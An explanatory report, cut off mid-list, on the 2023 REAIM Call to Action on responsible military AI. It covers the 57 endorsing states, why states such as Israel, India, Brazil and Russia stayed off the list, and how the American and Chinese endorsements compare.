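# Which states endorsed the 2023 REAIM Call to Action on military AI, and which did not

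## The Call to Action and the 57 names on its list

The REAIM Call to Action is a non-binding, 25-point statement on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). It came out of the first international summit on that subject, which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023 with South Korea as co-host. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Dutch government's list of the "countries and territories" that endorsed the statement has 57 names, including the United States and China but not Russia.

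Besides using AI in weapons, armed forces can use it to sift surveillance data, advise commanders, plan maintenance and defend networks. But for about a decade, nearly all of the diplomatic discussion was about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Vincent Boulanin recounts this in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter in the 2024 yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Governments argue about these weapons in Geneva, in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The Dutch government wanted to discuss other military uses of AI as well, and took care to present REAIM as an addition to the Geneva talks.

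### How the summit worked

In a letter to parliament on 23 June 2023, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers, Wopke Hoekstra and Kajsa Ollongren, trace the summit to a motion by the member Koopmans and others in April 2019. The letter is part of *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), a file of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. Boulanin and DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) both date the motion to 2021, but the ministers cite it by its document number, so 2019 is the safer date. According to Tobias Vestner's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published by Just Security the month after the summit, the Netherlands presented a roadmap at the UN General Assembly in 2022, then consulted other states region by region, talked to industry and held a workshop for experts.

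The summit's stated aims were modest and did not include agreeing on rules. The Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023* lists three: to move the topic up the political agenda, to get a wide range of people working on next steps, and to share knowledge.

Most of the two-day event was public. Universities, companies, campaigners and research institutes ran panels on subjects such as drone swarms, biased data, AI in nuclear command and the division of work between soldiers and machines. Vestner reports about 25 panels, while the ministers counted more than 45 break-out sessions, presumably using a broader definition. Companies showed products in an exhibition area, and viewers could follow the plenary sessions on YouTube.

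Eighty states, many of them represented by ministers, attended a closed government roundtable on the second day. The organisers had not invited Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. Hoekstra announced the Call to Action at the end of the summit.

The figure of 80 is well supported. Vestner gives it for the roundtable, the ministers gave it for national delegations, and the organisers used it in a tweet that Gizmodo quoted. DutchNews.nl put attendance at some 50 countries, which cannot be right because the same article reported that 60 of them signed. Estimates of total attendance vary more. The organisers tweeted a figure of 2,500 people from 100 countries, while the ministers later gave around 2,000 from more than 100.

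### What an endorser agreed to

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* is four pages long. It has a preamble, 16 points that mostly set out what the endorsers believe, and nine more, under the heading "Our call to action", that mostly make requests. The points on human responsibility and human oversight, which newspapers quoted as pledges, are both among the first 16.

Point 6 comes closest to a promise about how armed forces will behave. The endorsers note that AI can shape decisions, and they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when using it. This covers who is accountable for a decision but does not require a human to make it. A state could field a weapon that picks its own targets, hold a commander accountable for the results, and stay within the wording.

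In point 12, the endorsers reiterate the importance of safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". A cautious government could read this qualifier as a reason to build in more safeguards, because tired or hurried operators miss things, while a less cautious one could read it as an acknowledgement that people cannot supervise everything a fast machine does. The rest of the text does not clarify which reading is intended.

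Point 8 helps explain how governments that were acquiring military AI could endorse the Call to Action. In that point, they recognise that adopting AI too early, without enough research and testing, may cause inadvertent harm, and that adopting it too late may leave a country at a military disadvantage.

Point 19 invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI. It sets no deadline or minimum content, and states need not publish what they write. Several endorsers had already done this. The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, Britain and France had national policies, and all 30 NATO members had agreed to a common set of principles in 2021. Point 19 could be more useful to governments with no policy, and the Netherlands planned to fund regional training courses for officials on the basis of the Call.

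Point 25, the last, invites "all stakeholders worldwide" to join and sets no closing date. The preamble addresses companies, research institutions and international organisations as well as governments, but the official list includes only countries and territories.

The Call to Action uses soft verbs throughout. Seven of its 25 points open with "We recognise", five use "invite", and four use "encourage". The endorsers describe themselves as "committed" only once, in point 17, where they commit to continuing a global dialogue. The word "weapon" does not appear in the document.

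Some press reports made the Call's wording sound stronger than it is. DutchNews.nl reported a pledge to take appropriate safeguards, but the endorsers only reiterated that safeguards are important. Reuters reported that the signatories committed to using military AI in line with their international legal obligations, but in the preamble they only stress the importance of doing so. Even Boulanin, who follows these negotiations closely, describes a new global commission on AI as the key element of the Call. The Dutch hosts announced such a commission at the summit, but none of the Call's 25 points mentions it.

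The Call bans nothing, creates no duty to report, sets up no body to monitor countries, and has no review date. It is not a treaty, though news reports often say that countries "signed" it. Governments endorsed it by letting the Dutch foreign ministry put their names on a list. The Government of the Netherlands' page with that list, *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories*, gives endorsement a very light meaning. It says the listed countries underline the need to put responsible use of AI higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that help. Endorsing the Call did not mean joining the Political Declaration, a separate text that the United States launched at the same summit.

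Boulanin, who attended the summit, reports from his own observation that the organisers listed states as endorsers unless they opted out, and that they circulated the final text too late for some governments to study it properly. In their letter to the Tweede Kamer, the ministers wrote that countries had joined but did not describe the procedure. If Boulanin is right, a listed government may have considered the text and approved it, or its delegation may only have failed to object in time. This doubt probably matters less for the United States, which sent an under secretary of state to speak, than for a small delegation without specialists.

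### The 57 names

The Government of the Netherlands published the list in alphabetical order. The table below groups the names by region. Turkey and the three Caucasus states share a separate row because they could be placed in either Europe or Asia.

| Region | Endorsers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Moldova, Montenegro, Netherlands, North Macedonia, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Serbia, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom | 31 |
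| Turkey and the Caucasus | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Turkey | 4 |
| North America | Canada, United States | 2 |
| Latin America | Chile, Ecuador, El Salvador | 3 |
| East Asia, South-East Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, Japan, Malaysia, Mongolia, Singapore, South Korea | 7 |
| Middle East | Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Yemen | 6 |
| Africa | Morocco, Rwanda, Tunisia, Zimbabwe | 4 |

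The heading "countries and territories" comes with no explanation. The likeliest reason for it is Palestine, the only one of the 57 that is not a member of the United Nations. It has been a non-member observer state there since 2012. Neither the Netherlands nor South Korea recognised it as a state in 2023, and a heading that covers territories lets a host list Palestine without taking a position on its statehood. Diplomats also use the formula for Taiwan and Kosovo, but neither is on the list. Palestine already took part in the Geneva talks, which makes its presence on the list less surprising. Boulanin counts it among the delegations that criticised a draft there in May 2023 for leaving out ethics and human control.

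How broad the list looks depends a good deal on which group one measures it against.

| Group (membership in February 2023) | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent members of the UN Security Council | 4 of 5 | Russia |
| Nuclear-armed states | 4 of 9 | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia |
| Countries in the G20 | 11 of 19 | Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa |
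| European Union | 24 of 27 | Austria, Hungary, Ireland |
| NATO | 27 of 30 | Albania, Hungary, Iceland |
| African members of the UN | 4 of 54 | 50 states |
| Latin American and Caribbean members of the UN | 3 of 33 | 30 states |

Four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council endorsed the Call to Action. This is the most impressive figure, and Vestner puts it near the top of his analysis, but those four countries are fewer than half of the nuclear-armed states. Of the 57 endorsers, 31 belong to the EU, NATO or both. Finland and Sweden, which joined NATO later, also endorsed the call. Most of the 31 had already accepted NATO's more detailed principles, so their support for a vaguer text is not very surprising.

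The ministers told parliament that the endorsers were regionally diverse. Every inhabited continent is represented, but the list includes no country from South Asia or Central Asia, only Australia from Oceania, and only Rwanda and Zimbabwe from sub-Saharan Africa. The 26 endorsers from outside the EU and NATO best show how widely the Call appealed, and they are a varied group that includes China, Japan, Singapore, Yemen and El Salvador.

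Eighty delegations attended the summit in The Hague. More than a hundred UN members, including Ukraine, had no delegation there, so their absence from the list does not mean they refused to endorse. By Boulanin's count, 23 of the participating countries left without endorsing.

### Why some reports give 60

News reports of the summit gave a number higher than 57. Toby Sterling's *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023), written for Reuters, reported that more than 60 countries had signed. Other outlets ran the same story, including the South China Morning Post, as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. DutchNews.nl and Courthouse News Service's *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* both gave the number as 60. The Courthouse News article added that 20 other countries at the summit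 had not signed "as of Thursday", the closing day.

The correct number is 57, which is how many names the official list contains. Vestner gave that figure within weeks of the summit, and Boulanin gave it in the following year's yearbook. The Dutch government seems never to have claimed 60 in writing. Its announcement at the close of the summit gave no figure. In April 2023 civil servants at the foreign ministry wrote of "more than 50 countries" in an internal note, *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2023), and ministers repeated the phrase to parliament in June. Officials reporting a success would be unlikely to write "more than 50" if they had 60 names.

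The source of the figure of 60 is unclear. A footnote in the ministers' letter refers to the "current list" of supporters, which suggests that the list could change, but the ministers mention no withdrawals, and no version with 60 or more names is known. Somebody may have rounded up. The opt-out procedure may instead have produced a higher provisional total on the Thursday, before a few governments asked to come off the list. Or the figure may have been confused with attendance, since the caption to the Reuters group photograph also uses "more than 60 countries", for the people posing in it. The second explanation would be the most interesting, because it would mean that a few governments changed their minds, but the only evidence for it is the difference between the two totals.

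One online account of the summit makes a worse mistake by listing Russia, alongside China, as an endorser, one sentence after stating that Russia did not take part. It cites *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*, an article from the IET, a British engineering institution, which names the United States and China as the two signing countries. Russia was not invited, sent no delegation, and is not on the list.

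## States that stayed off the list

Courthouse News reported that the reasons some countries at the summit had not signed the Call to Action "weren't immediately clear" on the closing day. They are not much clearer now. Most explanations are inferences from what these governments said elsewhere, often years later.

Press reports also do not clearly distinguish three situations. Israel, India and others attended but did not endorse the Call to Action. Russia was not invited. Ukraine did not attend, according to Reuters.

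The official list contains only endorsers, so evidence that other states attended has to come from elsewhere. Sterling reported for Reuters that Israel took part, and Vestner's article for Just Security places India, Brazil and South Africa at the summit. The Philippines also attended. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *PH Calls for More Rules, Human Control at Military AI Summit* (2023) describes a speech that the department's undersecretary, Carlos Sorreta, gave at the ministerial roundtable. Austria's attendance is a little less certain, because Vestner lists it as a non-endorser but does not state that it attended. That leaves at least 17 of Boulanin's 23 non-endorsers unidentified.

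Ireland and Hungary are also missing from the list, but they may not have sent delegations, so their absence does not necessarily mean they declined to endorse the Call to Action. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists both as endorsers of the 2026 summit text.

| State | At the 2023 summit | Suggested reason for not endorsing | Status of that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
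| Israel | Attended | Fear of a disadvantage against its enemies | Press report, no official named |
| India | Attended | Preference for UN forums, or for waiting | Analysts' inference |
| Brazil | Attended | Priority for a treaty on autonomous weapons | Analysts' inference |
| South Africa | Attended | Priority for a treaty on autonomous weapons | Analysts' inference |
| Austria | Probably attended | Priority for a treaty on autonomous weapons | Analysts' inference |
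| Philippines | Attended | None given, though it backs a treaty | Unknown |
| Russia | Not invited | Had no opportunity to endorse | Organisers' decision |
| Ukraine | Reported absent | None given | Unknown |

If the list did work by opt-out, as Boulanin reports, states had to take a deliberate step to stay off it, but they were not necessarily rejecting the Call. Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, complained in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) that the Dutch government delivered the Call at the closing ceremony, leaving participants no chance to engage with it properly. This fits Boulanin's account of the late text. A delegation without instructions from its capital might have asked to come off the list for now, knowing that point 25 left the Call open.

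### Russia and Ukraine

The organisers left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine. It probably would not have endorsed the call anyway. In a submission reproduced in the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), Russia called the summits "non-inclusive" and divisive. It also thought it premature to agree on norms for "responsible" use, and said Western countries were promoting that concept on the basis of criteria unknown to international law.

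Russia wants to keep discussion of military AI in the Geneva expert group, where it can block a decision, and in the UN Disarmament Commission, to which all UN members belong. Two years of exclusion may have made its tone harsher. But Russia objects to the Call's idea of "responsible" use, and an invitation would not have removed that objection.

There is much less evidence about why Ukraine stayed off the list. Sterling wrote that it "did not attend", but did not say why or whether the organisers had invited it. Ukraine was using facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting against Russia at the time, so it may not have wanted to discuss restraints on such tools. Just as plausibly, its government may have had more urgent business during the war. Ukraine later endorsed the 2026 text.

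### Israel

The reason usually given for Israel's decision not to endorse comes from Ynet, an Israeli news site, which reported that Israel feared the commitment would put it at a disadvantage against its enemies. Ynet named no official and quoted no document, so the claim could come from a private briefing or be the reporter's own guess. The Jewish Press also cited no official and gave no reason for the decision, but compared it with Israel's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the Israeli government publicly explained the decision in 2023, the explanation was not widely reported.

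The reported motive fits the Call's text badly. Israel could have endorsed the Call without changing anything its forces did, and point 8 even acknowledges the risk of falling behind. The comparison with the nuclear treaty is also weak because the Call, unlike the treaty, is not binding. Israel might more sensibly have worried that nonbinding texts become rules over time, or that critics would quote the Call against it during a war, but this is a guess.

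Israel later supported other international texts on military AI. In November 2023, DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* noted that Israel was missing from the supporters of the American Political Declaration. By April 2025 Israel had joined them, writing in its submission to the UN Secretary-General that it had "recently endorsed" the Declaration and looked forward to joining future meetings. It had also voted for the General Assembly's resolution on military AI in December 2024.

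The Political Declaration is more specific than the Call, so a government that mainly feared commitments should have found it harder to accept. However, the Declaration came from Israel's closest ally. Israel was still not among the endorsers at the 2026 summit, which suggests that its difficulty may be with the REAIM process more than with non-binding texts in general.

Israel was not the only attendee that did not sign, though at least one outlet, the technology news site TechSpot, reported that it was. TechSpot's article closely follows the Reuters story, which may have led to the mistake. In that story, Sterling mentioned Israel as a participant that had not signed and mentioned no others, but he did not write that Israel was the only one.

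### India

India's case is puzzling because it has supported non-binding texts on autonomous weapons. Bharadwaj and Bhatt (2024), in *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, explain that India considers a treaty on these weapons premature. There is no agreed definition yet, and India argues that existing humanitarian law already covers any weapon, whatever technology it uses. India has instead backed a political declaration that would lead states to write their own national policies. The Call to Action does roughly the same for military AI as a whole.

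India most likely stayed off the list because it cares which forum governments use to agree on such a text. It chaired the Geneva expert group in 2017 and 2018, when the group was developing its guiding principles. In a working paper for that group, India committed to addressing autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. When the General Assembly voted in December 2023 to take up autonomous weapons as well, India voted against, arguing that this would duplicate the work in Geneva.

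Indian officials later extended the same preference to military AI more broadly. George (2025) told the Security Council on India's behalf, in *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, that states should settle arms control questions inclusively and "within the appropriate forums", and mentioned the Disarmament Commission and the General Assembly. In June 2026, as NDTV reported, the Indian ambassador Charanjeet Singh warned in Geneva that the growing number of separate initiatives carried a "real risk of fragmentation". He wanted smaller groupings of states to strengthen established processes rather than replace them.

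The meeting where Singh spoke is perhaps better evidence than the speech. The UN disarmament office convened it with the Netherlands and South Korea, and India co-sponsored it. So India was willing to work with the summit's hosts on the same subject once the UN was involved.

A less flattering reading is that India simply wants to keep its options open. Bharadwaj and Bhatt note that it plans to build autonomous systems for its own security. In *AI in Warfare*, an article for the New Delhi defence think tank CENJOWS, Prasad (2024) describes India as waiting to see what the summits lead to. In its *UNSG Submission*, India says it is committed to responsible military AI but wants any regulation to respect "national jurisdiction and competence". The submission does not mention the Call.

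The two explanations are compatible, since a forum that works by consensus lets India take part without accepting anything it dislikes. Neither comes from an Indian statement about February 2023. The forum explanation is better supported because Indian officials have made that argument themselves, though later and about other initiatives.

### The argument for a treaty first

Analysts have suggested that Brazil, South Africa and Austria had almost the opposite concern to India's. All three want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and India does not. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, by Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, names India, Russia and the United States as the countries that have most resisted one.

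Supporters of a treaty want to prohibit weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the others. Their objection is roughly that a text about "responsible" use prohibits nothing, so a government building such weapons can endorse it and then cite it as proof of good conduct. They also object that the new process takes up diplomats' and ministers' time and reduces the pressure for a treaty.

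Critics at the summit made this argument openly. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Courthouse News that the Call added "extra language that further obscures a way toward a legally binding instrument". Stop Killer Robots criticised both the Call and the American Declaration as efforts to resist the momentum towards a treaty.

Among governments, Egypt has come closest to making this argument. It is not on the 2023 list, though it is unclear whether it attended. In its 2025 reply to the UN, Egypt wrote that no meaningful discussion of military AI could overlook autonomous weapons, which it considered the most pressing threat. It asked for a single process under the UN and warned against competing ones and "undue distraction".

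The objection became clearer a week after the summit, when Costa Rica hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in San José on 23 and 24 February. Costa Rica's vice minister Christian Guillermet-Fernández had told an earlier meeting that "we cannot wait any longer", according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The conference produced the Belén Communiqué, whose supporters called for "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument".

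Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reports that 29 states participated and 33 backed the communiqué, apparently every UN member in Latin America and the Caribbean. The communiqué set no timetable for negotiations. But Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* points out that it made work on the issue outside Geneva more normal and brought in Caribbean states that are not represented there.

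This explains some non-endorsers better than others. Brazil's support for a treaty is well documented. With Chile and Mexico, it presented the Geneva group with elements for a set of rules in 2021, and the communiqué takes the same position. There is less evidence that this support is why Brazil did not endorse the Call. Vestner asked, without answering, whether supporters of a ban would see REAIM as a help or a risk to their goal, and gave Brazil, South Africa and Austria as examples of states that had not endorsed. The case for South Africa rests mainly on his description of it as wanting a complete ban. Neither Brazil nor South Africa is among the governments whose replies appear in the 2025 UN report.

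Austria's position does not fit the theory well. In its reply to the UN, Austria restated its support for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and also reported that it had endorsed the Political Declaration and the 2024 Blueprint for Action and was co-chairing a working group under the Declaration. It treats autonomous weapons as one issue within a larger field, and sees no conflict between a treaty on those weapons and voluntary norms for the rest. If Austria held the treaty-first objection in February 2023, it later dropped it.

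The Philippines is the only one of these governments with a statement from the summit itself. Sorreta told the roundtable that his country was among those pushing for a legally binding ban on weapons that can attack outside human control. The department's account does not mention the Call. The Philippines later endorsed the 2026 text.

### Treaty supporters that endorsed the Call

Wanting a treaty does not by itself explain why a state stayed off the list, since Chile and El Salvador both want one and are both on it. Chile co-wrote the 2021 paper with Brazil and Mexico, neither of which is on the list. In its reply to the UN, Chile confirmed that it had endorsed the summit documents of both 2023 and 2024.

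El Salvador endorsed the Call in The Hague and took part in the Costa Rica conference the following week. Its reply to the United Nations directly answers the objection that a treaty should come first. El Salvador wrote that binding law remains the ultimate goal, but the technology is moving faster than international law can, so it favours agreeing on responsible behaviour now and building legal commitments on that later. It wrote this two years after the endorsement, and its reasoning at the time may have been less clear. Still, the reply shows that a government can want a treaty and regard a non-binding text as a step towards one.

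Ecuador, the third Latin American endorser, is presumably also among the 33 states behind the communiqué. The other 30 stayed off the list, but many of them may never have sent a delegation to The Hague, so this is not strong evidence for the treaty-first explanation.

The region's treaty supporters still worked with the REAIM hosts afterwards. In June 2024, the foreign ministries of Chile and of Costa Rica, host of the treaty conference, organised a regional workshop on responsible military AI, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. Brazil and Mexico took part. Brazil may have had a treaty in mind when it declined to endorse the Call, but Chile wanted the same treaty and endorsed the Call, so something else must explain the difference. Brazil may have taken a firmer view of the risk, disliked the forum, or received the text too late to clear it with the capital.

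## What the American and Chinese endorsements were taken to show

News reports in February 2023 focused less on the states that had not endorsed the Call to Action than on the United States and China, which had both endorsed it although they were competing over AI. The Dutch hosts took this as a sign that rivals could share an agenda. Other observers noted that each power had used the summit to promote its own programme. Critics thought the Call to Action was so weak that endorsing it revealed very little.

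### Rivals behind one agenda

Hoekstra (2023) said in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* that the summit's "biggest return" was the signal it sent to the world. He said the participants wanted to strengthen an international legal order under severe pressure.

In the same speech he said that more than 60 countries had endorsed the Call. The Dutch government published the text, so it did give that figure in writing at least once, and reporters probably took it from him. The list of 57 names is dated 21 February, five days later, so a few governments could have come off the list in between.

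Earlier that day Hoekstra (2023) had told ministers why the hosts were not seeking a ban. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, he recalled the 1995 protocol that outlawed blinding laser weapons before any army had deployed them. He thought AI was a harder case because it is only code, which can do good as well as harm, so it needed a different approach from traditional arms control. In the closing speech he called this approach risk management. If the task is to manage risk, it makes sense to want the biggest developers of military AI in the discussion early, even if that means a vague text.

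In their June letter to the Dutch House of Representatives, the ministers called the United States and China the two most important players in the field. They counted the two countries' support as part of the proof that a broad global dialogue had begun, which they considered essential for effective regulation later. Civil servants at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote more bluntly in the April note that binding agreements only make sense if enough countries support them.

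In their article for Just Security, Vestner and Juliette François-Blouin, his colleague at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also valued the breadth of support. The idea of "responsible AI" had belonged mainly to the United States and NATO, and the summit extended it to more states and to uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons. But they described the Call as vague and cautious, and observed that Western states and their partners were largely driving the discussion. Neither they nor the Dutch government claimed that the United States and China had agreed on rules.

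### The American Political Declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on the day it endorsed the Call. Hoekstra saw no conflict between the two and thanked the United States for already responding to the Call. Courthouse News reported that Bonnie Jenkins, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the closing session that the Declaration was "the spirit of the summit coming to life". Vestner and François-Blouin pointed out, however, that neither document mentions the other.

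Like the Call, the Declaration is non-binding, but it is much more specific. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the 12 guidelines as launched, which the United States revised before other countries publicly joined. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the revised version, which Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop.

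| Guideline for states, February 2023 | Version of November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Take steps such as legal reviews so that forces use AI in line with international law | Kept, with a call to consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons | Removed |
| Have senior officials oversee high-consequence AI, including weapons | Kept |
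| Adopt, publish and implement principles for military AI | Kept, without "publish" |
| Exercise appropriate care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Kept, without the words on human judgment |
| Minimise unintended bias | Kept |
| Use auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Kept, but auditable by a state's own defence personnel |
| Train people to understand what the systems can and cannot do | Kept, with a mention of over-trust in machines |
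| Give systems explicit, well-defined uses | Kept |
| Test systems throughout their life and monitor those that keep learning | Kept |
| Build in ways to detect unintended consequences and shut down a misbehaving system | Kept, as examples of suitable safeguards |
| Continue discussions, including on exports of military AI | Moved to a list of commitments, without exports |

Most of this was existing American policy. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, identifies only the nuclear guideline as a significant innovation. But the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment at a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

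The reference to human judgment had drawn immediate criticism. Sterling reported that Human Rights Watch challenged Washington to define "appropriate". The phrase was gone by November, although the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still used it.

CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) notes that no other government publicly signed on to the February version. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states, according to Steene and Jenks. The total was 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), written for the Defense Department's news service. The cuts, particularly the removal of the nuclear guideline, may have made the text easier to accept, but Washington had also been asking other governments for comments.

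By March 2024 there were 54 endorsers. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) describes a two-day meeting that month where they planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The State Department's list reached 58 names in November 2024. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the process stopped when the American administration changed in 2025.

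China never joined the Declaration. In November 2023, Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* cited analysts who thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options. The United States had already removed the nuclear guideline by then, so the guideline cannot explain why China was still absent. A simple preference for the UN cannot explain it either, since China had endorsed the Call outside the UN. A more likely obstacle is that Washington had written the Declaration and was inviting others to adopt it.

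### What China said in The Hague

Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, represented China at the summit and told the ministers that countries should "oppose seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI". SHINE's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance* has the fullest account of the speech. Tan wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and he wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice. He also objected to "man-made barriers" in science and technology, by which he most likely meant American restrictions on technology exports.

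The South China Morning Post's headline summary set the American framework beside China's recommendation to work through the UN. The two positions did differ, but few people in February 2023 argued at length that the Call concealed a division. That reading comes mostly from comparing the speeches, and it is easy to overstate. Tan was repeating an established position. In December 2021 the same newspaper had reported China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, as saying that his country opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". A Chinese paper from that month also contained the line about barriers. Both remarks came more than a year before the United States launched its Declaration, so neither was a response to it.

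Beijing wanted a forum where it had more support, while Washington wanted other countries to support a text it had already written. Jenkins said Washington was "open to engagement with any country that is interested in joining us". But in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, State Department spokesman Vedant Patel encouraged others to help build a consensus around the principles "we articulated in our political declaration".

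### A text too weak to tell

Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht, thought the American proposal was a "missed opportunity" and the Call was too weak. She told Reuters that states could develop military AI "in any way they see fit" as long as they could call it responsible, and asked where the enforcement mechanism was. If she was right, governments could endorse the Call whether or not they planned to restrain their armed forces, and the list of endorsers would not show which of them did.

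Stop Killer Robots called both texts "vague and incoherent". It also called the Declaration a significant step backwards for the United States, because it prohibits no autonomous weapons, whereas the United States and five allies had recognised in a written proposal at the Geneva talks that some must be prohibited. That judgement now looks too strong, because in May 2023 the United States and six other states proposed draft articles in Geneva that again covered prohibited weapons. The United States seems to have taken different positions in different forums, which is a reason to be careful about inferring its policy from any one text.

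A milder critique came from the Singapore research institute RSIS. Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, argued that the Call lacked concrete plans and did not distinguish between, say, logistics software and killer robots. Teeratanabodee wanted the Call to urge its supporters to draw up national roadmaps, so that their progress could be checked at the next summit.

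Teeratanabodee also complained that companies and civil society had no part in drafting a text that praised their involvement. The Dutch ministers wrote that the Call reflected conversations with both groups, but consultation gave them a smaller role than drafting would have.

These critics wrote about the Call and the Declaration and said little about US-China relations, but their argument weakens any large conclusion drawn from the two countries' endorsements.

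Vestner and François-Blouin acknowledged that the Call was unspecific but thought it politically significant because it committed a large group of states to keeping the subject on the international agenda. Teeratanabodee called such a dialogue essential. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (2026), described the summits as an important bridge between UN diplomats, who often concentrate on restrictions, and armed forces that are already buying and using AI. A stricter text might have kept away some of the governments whose forces are doing so.

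American and Chinese attendance is a good reason to have held the summit, but a weaker reason to value the list of endorsements, because India and Israel also attended and neither endorsed the Call. The American and Chinese endorsements added a public record that both governments supported further talks.

### What endorsement cost

What the American and Chinese endorsements show depends first on whether either government gave anything up. The United States gave up almost nothing, since the Pentagon had already adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a plan to implement them in 2022. It had also updated its directive on autonomous weapons three weeks before the summit. On the day the United States endorsed the Call, it was asking other countries to accept more demanding commitments.

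China had also accepted most of the Call's substance beforehand. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) urged countries to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" and to avoid using it prematurely where the consequences could be serious. It said that weapons must remain under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time, that humans must bear final responsibility, and that operators need training. The paper is firmer on human control than the Call, which stresses human responsibility and oversight but qualifies the oversight by mentioning people's limited time and capacities.

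If China conceded anything by endorsing the Call, the concession was diplomatic. Two American allies hosted the summit outside the UN and left out Russia. The Call's vocabulary was also American. The note for the American Society of International Law traces responsible military AI to a 2018 Pentagon strategy. The Call omitted China's warning about hegemony and absolute advantage, and instead acknowledged that a country could fall behind by adopting AI too late. China's endorsement is therefore slightly more informative than the American one.

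Endorsing may also have benefited Beijing. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* had interpreted the 2021 paper as an attempt to present China as a responsible international player, and supporting the Call served the same purpose while requiring little of China. Chinese media gave the endorsement little attention. CGTN's *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) led with Tan's speech and attributed the news of the signing to Reuters, while SHINE's article on the speech did not mention the Call. Two articles are limited evidence, but they do not suggest that Beijing was presenting the endorsement as a major step.

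### Two meanings of "responsible"

Jenkins told the summit that the American approach was "responsible speed", which meant pursuing the benefits of AI while attending to safety and the law of war. Steene and Jenks quote a Pentagon strategy that describes appropriate care as reducing risks while "enabling AI development at the pace the Department needs". In this usage, a responsible military tests its systems, trains its people and obeys the law, and can do so while trying to stay well ahead of China.

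In its 2021 paper, China asks for many of the same precautions. But it uses the words "prudent and responsible" in a passage on strategic security, next to a demand that countries, "especially major countries", refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs made the same connection in a later statement. By that standard, an American force could follow all 12 guidelines and still behave irresponsibly if it was seeking such an advantage.

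The Chinese standard is less restrictive than it sounds. The 2021 paper accepts that countries will develop advanced weapons for legitimate defence, and it does not explain when an advantage becomes absolute. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is more precise, and very permissive. It suggests prohibiting autonomous weapons that have all five of these characteristics:

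- a lethal payload
- no human intervention or control during the entire task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- killing regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- an ability to learn and expand its functions beyond human expectations

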